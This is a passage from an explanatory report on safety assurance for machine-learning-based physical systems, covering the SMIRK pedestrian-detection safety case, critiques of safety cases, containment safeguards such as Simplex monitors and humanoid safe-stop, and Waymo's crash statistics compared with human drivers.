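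The team deliberately chose an easy operational design domain. The car drives on a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h and without other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stays upright and moves in a straight line. Even so, AMLAS required 34 pieces of evidence.

A workshop identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something harmless ("ghost braking"), which the driver could not prevent. The data had to cover every type of pedestrian in the simulator's catalogue, at distances from 10 to 100 metres. Scripts ran 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures and 20 for each of five plain shapes, such as cubes and cones. The network trained on three of the adults. The final test used three figures that were new to the network: a woman, a child and a male construction worker.

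The network tended to mistake some of the shapes for people, so the team added an out-of-distribution check, which rejects objects unlike those in the training data. The check uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the picture of the object and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on that data, it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly. If the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold, SMIRK discards the detection. The table gives the results on the final test data.

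| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The check removed most false detections, but SMIRK then missed nearby pedestrians about 18 times as often. In the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the woman, all within 50 metres. Since each pedestrian went through the same scenarios, SMIRK must have missed the construction worker in 8% or 9% of the close-range images, probably because nobody in the training data was dressed like him. That is above the 7% limit, but the average over the three pedestrians is well below it. Borg and colleagues treat children as the most difficult group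 and conclude that SMIRK met every requirement.

Another of the passes is doubtful even on average. The written requirements allow two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but in the results Borg and colleagues compare a measured 2.3% with a limit of 3%.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it began to brake for every pedestrian at the first opportunity, but the car still hit two of them. One pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was moving at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second when it hit. The car avoided the construction worker in all four encounters that included him.

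These results do not cover real roads. In the simulation, the scenery hardly changed apart from moving clouds, every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and the only objects SMIRK could mistake for a person were plain shapes. The safety case also excludes anyone sitting or lying in the road. Borg and colleagues add that their industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project removed most traces of who had contributed what.

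Researchers have since tried harder kinds of learning and real hardware. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error. Its example is a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a safety case for a drone that inspects underground mines and must find its own way back if it loses its signal. In another example, engineers checked 20 requirements for a robot arm meant to catch space debris. Some seemed to be met in simulation until tests on a physical arm exposed the limits of the hardware. The report concludes that assuring autonomous systems remains an unsolved problem.

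### From a risk target to a score on images

The safety of the whole machine is measured as harm per mile or per hour, but developers measure a detector's performance on images. For the stop signs, the first conversion is division. If a car is allowed to miss one sign in 100,000 miles and passes 5,000 signs in that distance, it is allowed to miss one sign in 5,000.

The next conversion, from signs to frames, is less reliable because the misses may all fall on the same few objects, as with the taxi's blind spot. If a detector always recognises 19 signs out of 20 but never recognises the twentieth, because its paint has faded, it finds signs in 95% of frames but misses signs at 250 times the permitted rate. Paterson and colleagues' requirement covers "any stop sign", which arguably rules out such a detector. But the developers' target is set in mean average precision, and an average doesn't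 require the detector to find any particular sign. Testing each condition separately restores some of the protection, provided that someone has listed faded paint as a condition.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, divide up the target more formally. They identify hazards systematically and then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard. With a probability for each failure, engineers can calculate how reliable each component has to be. If the taxi overlooks a pedestrian only when both camera and lidar fail, and each fails once in 1,000 encounters, the taxi overlooks a pedestrian once in a million encounters, provided the failures are independent. If the lidar also fails in a tenth of the cases where the camera does, the rate rises to once in 10,000.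 Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, advise engineers not to assume independence and to measure the correlation where they can.

For the learned component itself, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input in use. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

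P(error) = Σ pᵢλᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets such an input wrong. This corrects for test data that don't match real use. SMIRK's final test is an example, because about a third of its pedestrians were construction workers. If only 1% of the people on a real road were, SMIRK's expected miss rate within 50 metres would fall from 3.2% to below 1%. The lower figure would be a better estimate of total risk, but the construction worker would be in as much danger as before.

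SMIRK's results also show that recognition scores can be only loosely related to harm. In both collisions, the network had recognised the pedestrian immediately, so better recognition would not have helped. Conversely, the tests count a detection as false if the box around a real person is much too small, even though braking would be right. The team took the 93% accuracy target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and tested whether it was adequate for SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of injuries.

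### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Leveson (2016), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, is the best-known critique of the safety case approach. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems identified by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. An engineer whose job is to argue that a taxi is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once there is enough, even when acting in good faith. SMIRK's team set a limit on the average, which passed, and the construction worker's results stayed in a table. Hobbs (2015), *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce.

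The most damaging example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team at the Ministry of Defence had written a safety case for the aircraft. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books. The government asked a senior barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it missed the key dangers.

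The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident, according to passages in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The Nimrod Review shows that a safety case can be worthless, though its author thought a good one would have saved 14 lives. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* draws the more pessimistic lesson and warns of a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safe.

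Leveson has also argued that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. Wilkinson, in *Review of “The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation”*, calls this a bold statement. The comparison can't show whether safety cases cause or prevent accidents, because offshore drilling was dangerous long before Britain required them. A fair test would compare similar operators with and without safety cases, which is difficult when a regulator imposes them on a whole industry at once.

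Supporters concede much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped develop the York methods, accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk but reject other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project. On effectiveness, they reply that hardly anyone has established whether most other safety activities work or are worth their cost. That is a fair point about the alternatives, but a regulator considering safety cases still lacks evidence that they reduce accidents.

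### Doubts, challengers and indicators

One remedy for bias is to make engineers write their doubts into the argument. The AMLAS templates have places for assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties, and engineers must also keep a log of the component's known errors. SMIRK's log lists the network's poor performance on partly hidden pedestrians and distant children, and the autoencoder's unreliability within 10 metres. The construction worker isn't in the log, because engineers can record only the doubts they have. Some researchers would also calculate a numerical confidence in the top claim, but NASA researchers knew of little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results.

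Independent reviewers can look for doubts the authors missed. SMIRK's developers held two formal inspections and had a different company run the final tests on data they had kept separate. These checks still did not catch the problem with the construction worker or the changed limit on missed sequences. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Independence therefore helps only if the reviewers search for mistakes. Access to the raw results also helps, since anyone can find the problem with the construction worker in SMIRK's published counts.

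The most promising reply is to keep testing the argument after the machine goes into service. A safety performance indicator is a measurement, with a limit set in advance, that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the taxi's case assumes that the camera software overlooks one in 10,000 of the people whom the lidar tracks. The fleet can count these misses on every journey. If it finds five in 10,000, the assumption is false, and the maker may learn this before the taxi hits anyone. However, the indicator doesn't count people whom both the camera and the lidar overlook.

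Monitoring can also expose hazards that nobody had considered. Paterson and colleagues describe a case in which engineers had used AMLAS for a program that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. Use of the program revealed that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. This was a new hazard, and the engineers had to reopen their hazard analysis.

### What a software update does to the evidence

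The evidence in a safety case applies to one version of the machine. Suppose SMIRK's engineers add pictures of construction workers to the training data. Retraining can change any of the network's 7.5 million parameters, so the new network may be better at detecting construction workers but worse at detecting children. In conventional software, an engineer who changes one function can usually trace which other parts use it and concentrate the tests there. Nobody can reliably trace the effects of retraining in this way, so the engineers have to test the network on all the pedestrian figures again.

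The developers also need new test images. The final test was good evidence because they had never used those images before. Once they have studied the failures and retrained the network to fix them, a better score on the same images may only mean that the network now handles this particular construction worker.

A new software library, a different camera or a compressed copy of the existing model may alter a learned component's results, even if nobody retrains the model. Under AMLAS, engineers therefore repeat the deployment stage whenever they install an updated component. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis as well when a safety-related component changes.

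Evidence from driving is the slowest to replace. A fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 20 hours a day, would need 150 days to drive the three million hours needed to confirm that the taxi's blind spot affects only one encounter in ten million. A maker that updated its software every month would never finish, unless it could argue that the hours driven with earlier versions still count. That argument is easy to make if the update changes only the passengers' screen. If it replaces the pedestrian detector, the maker has to show, without relying on the old hours, that the new detector has no blind spots that the old one lacked.

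## The containment view: surround the learned component with conventional safeguards

Many machine-safety engineers would rather base the safety claim on conventional safeguards, such as a steel fence around the robot, than on evidence about its neural network. A software update can invalidate months of that evidence, but it doesn't weaken the fence. In their view, nobody needs to trust the learned component as long as something simpler limits what the motors can do. If a robot arm that has learned to sort parcels suddenly throws one, the fence stops the parcel, and if someone opens the gate, a switch cuts the power.

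*From bits to atoms* gives another reason to put safeguards outside the model. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, and checking the wording does not show whether the movement is safe for a particular robot in its surroundings. The survey therefore recommends hardware safeguards and runtime checks that block unsafe commands.

### Guards, stop buttons and force limits

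Engineers usually protect people from a fixed machine with a fence or a light curtain, a row of invisible beams that stops the machine when someone interrupts a beam. They treat an emergency stop button as a supplement, since it helps only if someone sees the danger and presses it.

They can also calculate how often such a safeguard will fail. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, cite a worked example from Siemens, their employer, for an emergency stop on a conventional machine. The estimated rates of dangerous failure are:

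- the button and its monitoring: 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ per hour;
- the safety controller that processes the signal: 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ per hour;
- two contactors, the heavy-duty switches that cut the power: 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in roughly 136 million hours. That meets the strictest level of ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. The calculation doesn't include the software that moves the machine, so the maker could retrain it without changing the result.

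Engineers can limit how hard a robot arm hits people who work beside it. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how a force limit becomes a speed limit. Engineers treat the body part as a spring of stiffness k, which absorbs an energy of F²/2k by the time the force reaches the permitted maximum F. The energy of the impact is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed and μ combines the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Setting the two energies equal gives the speed limit, v = F/√(μk). With invented values of 200 newtons, 8 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre, the limit is about 0.45 metres per second.

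Speed limits in practice can be much lower. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured impact forces for an arm that tightens screws on an engine block. They derived limits of 0.05 metres per second where the arm might hit someone's head, 0.1 for the chest and 0.2 for the thighs. The arm took 35 seconds to finish the job when it moved at the lowest of these speeds throughout. It took 27 seconds with a laser scanner that slowed it only when something came near, and just under 23 with a camera system that used learned software to recognise individual body parts. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to put learned perception into the safeguard itself, which weakens the claim that the safeguard is simple.

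### The separation distance

A robot can also move fast while nobody is near, provided it stops before anyone reaches it. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, sets the minimum distance at which the robot must begin to respond:

distance = human travel + robot travel during reaction + robot stopping distance + allowances

In symbols, S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + A. v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, T_r is the system's reaction time, T_s is the time the robot needs to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. The allowances, A, cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 when the person is within half a metre.

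Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. Allowances add another 0.2 metres. The last column shows how the required distance changes if the sensor fails to detect the person for the first half second.

| Part of the distance | Immediate detection | Detection 0.5 s late |
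|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m | 1.6 × 1.0 = 1.6 m |
| Robot travel during reaction | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 m | 1.0 × 0.6 = 0.6 m |
| Robot stopping distance | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Allowances | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Total | 1.3 m | 2.6 m |

If the engineers planned for a separation of 1.3 metres, the person and the robot meet before the robot has begun to brake. They approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so they close the gap in the half second the sensor takes to detect the person.

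The distance can be very short if the sensors and the robot are fast. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) applies the formula to a commercial arm that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in a tenth of a second. Even at 5 metres per second, the arm needs only 0.236 metres, plus the allowances for the sensor that locates the person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate every position the robot and the person could reach in the next few moments. These methods let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away, assuming it can measure the person's position continuously.

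Learned detectors are much slower. In Bricher and Müller's tests of four of them, the longest delays between an event and the robot's reduced speed ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds. Because the person keeps moving in that time, the required separation distance grows by 0.49 to 1.30 metres. Faster computers would shorten the delay, but Bricher and Müller found that the software did not recognise a human body in some poses, and no separation distance is large enough to protect someone the system never detects. They tested with a single person and describe their system as a feasibility study that should not yet be installed in a factory.

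### Simplex: a simple controller that can take over

Engineers can't fence off a driverless taxi, so they build the limit into its control system. The learned software drives, while a separate, simpler runtime monitor checks its commands and can override them. The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, combines an advanced controller that doesn't need to be verified, a simple backup controller that has been verified, and a decision module that switches between them.

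The difficult part is deciding when to switch, because the backup must take over while it can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety constraint, and as recoverable if the backup can keep the machine safe from then on. A taxi travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall 5 metres away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

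Suppose the taxi's backup controller does nothing except brake in a straight line. On a wet road it needs 24 metres to stop, so any state with more than 24 metres of clear road is recoverable. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the taxi covers another 1.4 metres between checks, so the monitor must trigger the brakes when the clear distance falls to about 25.5 metres. At longer distances, the monitor leaves the learned software in control. Retraining that software doesn't change the calculation, which depends only on the brakes, the road surface and the monitor.

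Formal driving-distance rules extend the idea to moving traffic. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, calculates how far a vehicle must stay behind the one in front. It assumes that the leading vehicle brakes as hard as it can, while the follower reacts late and brakes less hard. If both travel at 50 km/h, and the follower takes half a second to react without speeding up, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared while the leader brakes at 7, the gap must be at least 17 metres. In aviation, the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use runtime monitors and backup functions to bound the behaviour of complex software that engineers cannot fully verify.

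Engineers disagree about how much of a Simplex system they have to verify in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designs that focus verification mostly on the backup, the monitor and the switching logic with others that assume nothing about the backup's safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach and replace advance proofs about the backup with checks during operation. They prove that their design is safe and apply it to simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. The networks occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

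These proofs depend on conditions that a real machine may not meet. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is guaranteed to stay safe only if the backup controller and the decision module run correctly. The original design protects only against mistakes in the advanced controller, which is still useful when that controller is the part nobody can verify. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for such machines as a practical complement to testing and verification.

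### The monitor also has to perceive

A monitor that compares stopping distance with clear distance needs a reliable estimate of the clear distance. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second. The robot travels 0.3 metres during its reaction time of 0.25 seconds, then another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, its stopping distance is 0.95 metres. If the robot can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, the monitor should reject the command to drive on.

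Suppose someone has left a pallet in the aisle and the robot's map is out of date. The monitor uses the map, finds plenty of free space and lets the command through. The formula is correct, the software works as designed, and the robot hits the pallet. ISO 21448 addresses hazards like this, which occur without a fault, but here the hazard arises in the safeguard. Or's remedy is a further check on whether the robot's picture of its surroundings is reliable enough to act on. That check needs some evidence about the aisle other than the map.

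The taxi has the same weakness when it meets the pedestrian in the dark coat. If the monitor gets its list of objects from the camera software, and that software misses the pedestrian, the monitor calculates that the road is clear and leaves the brakes off. A monitor with its own lidar would do much better. It could brake for anything solid in the lane, without having to identify the object as a person. This avoids the problem of defining "person" in pixels and is the containment view's best answer to the argument from blind spots.

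Containment does not solve the whole problem. A monitor that reacts to every lidar reflection will make the taxi brake needlessly for clouds of steam and drifting plastic bags. Engineers can filter out such objects, but each filter could also discard a person. The monitor must also anticipate movement. If someone steps off the kerb 15 metres ahead on a wet road, a taxi travelling at 50 km/h is no longer in a recoverable state, however quickly the lidar detects them. To prevent this, the monitor would have to slow the taxi for everyone on the pavement who might step out, or predict who will. Slowing for everyone makes the taxi much less useful, and engineers normally use learned software for the prediction.

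Engineers also cannot assume that the camera and the lidar fail independently. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components can share software, communications, calibration or a power supply. If a technician misaligns the mounting that holds both sensors, they may both place a pedestrian in the wrong lane.

*Certified Control* (2021) proposes a way to keep the monitor simple while still letting it check the vehicle's surroundings. The main controller, which can use any learned software, has to submit evidence with each command, such as the lidar points that show the lane ahead is clear. The monitor only checks this evidence, which is easier than finding it, so the monitor can be small enough for engineers to verify formally. The lidar still has to detect pedestrians, and showing that it does requires measurements of real people wearing coats.

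### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A stop button protects people from a fixed arm because the arm is harmless without power. But a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if someone cuts the power in mid-stride, it falls and may hit the person who pressed the button. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which it can hold only while its motors, sensors and balancing software all work. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap, because machine-safety standards assume that a machine is safe once its power is off.

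Ding and colleagues measured the gap on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid robot that carried a cube between two points in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a safety controller sent the stop command by radio. They could assess everything up to the radio command with established methods. They could not give a failure rate for the rest, because the stop depends on the robot's balancing software instead of the two contactors used in the Siemens example.

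The team interrupted the radio link twelve times, in four ways. Each time the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve successes in a row are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The stopping time is also long for such a small workspace. A person walking at the standard speed covers 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds, which is more than the length of the workspace's shorter side. The robot can't brake harder, because an abrupt halt may topple it, and in mid-step it must put its foot down before it can stand still.

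In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to predict whether an emergency stop will succeed. They simulate stops from many moments in a task, with extra simulations near the boundary between success and failure. The monitor can then trigger a stop before the robot reaches a state from which it can no longer stop safely. It estimates Simplex's recoverable states from data because calculating them exactly is too hard for a machine with so many joints.

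*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with 179,650 simulated stops from human postures and movements that were not in the software's training data. The robot came to a stable stand in 96.4% of them. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second and dropped somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second. When the monitor predicts that a stop will fail, it switches the robot to a damped fall, in which the joints resist the movement so the robot falls less violently.

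The monitor's predictions helped identify which stops would fail. Long and colleagues also triggered ten stops near the riskiest moment of each of 59 recorded movements. Of the 510 stops where the monitor had rated the danger low, 9 failed, compared with 45 of the 50 where it had rated the danger high.

Even so, the monitor approved 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail. Of the stops it approved, 99.78% succeeded. If Long and colleagues calculated both figures from the same simulated stops, the monitor approved only about two-thirds of the stops that would have worked, and the robot would have lowered itself to the floor unnecessarily in the rest. A stricter threshold would reduce the dangerous approvals but make the robot lower itself unnecessarily more often. About two in every thousand approved stops failed, which is far worse than engineers expect of contactors, although the figures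 are not directly comparable because one is per stop and the other per hour. A humanoid's safeguard therefore contains a learned component that needs its own evidence.

### Stopped robotaxis and stranded fleets

A driverless taxi stays upright when it stops, but it can block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco recorded at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work. The fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, but they delayed crews and occupied firefighters who should have been attending to the emergency.

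In many such incidents, the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation safely. A runtime monitor that checks only for collisions would record this as a success. But the people at risk are the patient waiting for the ambulance and the family in the burning house, and the monitor's calculation of clear distance does not include them. A minimal risk manoeuvre that clears the lane would help them, but the backup controller would have to find a gap in traffic, check for cyclists and interpret a firefighter's hand signals. Those tasks require much of the perception that made the main controller so hard to verify.

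Stops can also coincide. Suppose each of 1,000 taxis makes an emergency stop once in 1,000 hours of driving. If the stops are independent, one taxi stops every hour on average, and remote staff can deal with it. If the taxis all depend on the same mobile network and it fails, they may all stop at once, and the staff can't reach any of them. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding of this kind, which observers attributed to a concert overloading the mobile network elsewhere in the area. They ask what would happen after an earthquake, when communications and traffic lights might fail together and ambulances would most need clear streets.

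Each taxi in such a fleet can satisfy its own containment argument by stopping without hitting anybody. The maker can find the danger only by analysing the whole fleet, including the services the cars share and the roads they would block by stopping.

### Standards for industrial and legged robots

The standards are most mature for fixed robots. In February 2025, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other its installation in a workplace. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists changes including clearer functional safety requirements, a test for the maximum force of certain robots, and rules on cybersecurity where it affects safety. According to The Robot Report, the revision also incorporates requirements for robots that work beside people, previously in ISO/TS 15066. The part on installation grew from 72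 to 223 pages, and the United States adopted both parts in its national standard later that year, as ANSI reports.

No equivalent exists yet for robots that balance themselves. BSI, the British standards body, explains the gap in a proposal. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, and the service robot standard doesn't apply to industrial sites.

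The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for any industrial robot that could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. By June 2026, ISO had started consulting its committee members on a draft. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

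Manufacturers are already building humanoid robots without the standard. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expected to exceed 100,000 for the year. Until the standard appears, a factory that buys one can use established methods for the light curtain and the safety controller, but it has no agreed way to certify the robot's own stop.

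### Where containment is enough

Containment works well for a parcel-sorting arm bolted to the floor. A light curtain can detect an approaching person without recognising what a person looks like. The arm stays still without power or software, and stopping it blocks nobody's way. Engineers can therefore leave the network's accuracy out of the collision argument and need no AMLAS-style evidence for it. They still have to measure the stopping time and show that no one can reach the arm from behind the curtain, but that argument is short, and machine-safety engineers have long experience in checking arguments of this kind.

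The fence may no longer be necessary. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a testing company had certified its fixed arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm moves at up to 10 metres per second without a fence, and adjusts its speed when its built-in sensors detect people. The certificate covers the arm's safety functions at the second-highest level of ISO 13849-1.

Containment reduces the risk from a driverless taxi or a walking humanoid, but it can't show on its own that the machine is safe. A lidar monitor would detect many of the pedestrians the camera misses, and a stop monitor would prevent some falls. The maker must still show how often the lidar misses someone, how often the balancing software fails, and what happens to everyone else when the machine stops.

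Speed and force limits apply only to how the robot moves, even inside a fenced cell. An arm can stay within those limits while placing a bottle of solvent on a hot plate. Engineers can forbid that action if they think of it, or keep solvents out of the cell. In a kitchen or a hospital ward, where the robot may handle thousands of objects, they cannot list every harmful combination in advance, so part of the protection has to come from the model's own training.

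## The track-record view: let crash statistics decide

Supporters of the track-record view would judge physical AI systems by the injuries they cause, rather than by safeguards such as fences, monitors and training. They argue that driverless cars should be allowed to operate if they hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, even if no one can explain why the software works. NetChoice, an American advocacy group, takes this position and objects to proposed laws that would require a paid driver in every robotaxi.

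The view's criterion is a positive risk balance, meaning that the new system prevents more harm than it causes. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe how this worked for airbags. By one estimate, airbags had caused 320 American deaths by the start of 2009. By another, frontal airbags had saved 50,457 lives by 2017. The balance is clearly positive, although the harm and the benefit fell on different people.

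### The lives lost to delay

About 108 people a day died on American roads in 2024. If driverless cars would prevent some of those deaths, a regulator who waits for better evidence is also taking a risk. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, models two policies. One allows driverless cars on the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves found that waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of their scenarios, and that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

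The model assumes that someone can tell when a car has become 10% safer, which turns out to be very hard.

Waymo, the robotaxi company whose figures supporters cite most, makes a more limited claim than they do. It cites the RAND study to argue against waiting for perfection, but it relies on its safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It then uses the crash record to check that decision.

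### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate totals, several of them calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

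| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
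| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance could not plausibly explain differences this large. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals, which suit counts of rare events. By this method, a fleet with three serious crashes could have a true average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance. Compared with the benchmark of 58, that is a reduction of 85% to 99%. For all injury crashes, the interval is narrower, roughly 79% to 85%.

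Some of the local figures are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and by luck alone they would have none about 15% of the time.

Rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement of the types in the table. Each involves one vehicle hitting another, so human drivers would have been the ones hit in roughly half of the 169 expected cases. In almost all of Waymo's 88, the Waymo car was probably the one hit. Waymo's cars therefore seem to rear-end other vehicles very rarely, but to be rear-ended about as often as human-driven cars.

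### How the benchmark is built

For the counties where it operates, Waymo takes human crashes from police records and miles driven from state traffic data. The comparison includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, which excludes freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because a taxi service goes where its customers are. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, report that after the commercial launch in San Francisco, the human crash rate on the company's mix of streets was more than 30% above the county average.

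Analysts can also easily compare crash rates that use different units. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi with one crash in 100 miles would look twice as dangerous as these drivers if an analyst compared its rate with one crash in 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts vehicles in crashes for both its robotaxis and human drivers.

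The other concerns crashes not reported to the police. Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal government, while human drivers fail to report about 32% of crashes with injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to correct for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

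The method leaves out crashes in which the Waymo makes no contact with anyone. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one from October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV tried to drive round it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police data also leave out vehicles that made no contact, so the same rule applies to robotaxis and human drivers. But if robotaxis stop in strange places more often than people do, the rule leaves out more of the harm they cause.

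### What independent analysts accept and dispute

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicates and incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported, such as a scrape on the way into a car park, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate 68% below that of human drivers for all such crashes and 81% below for those with injuries. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own. However, Waymo's overall crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, though the Austin sample was small.

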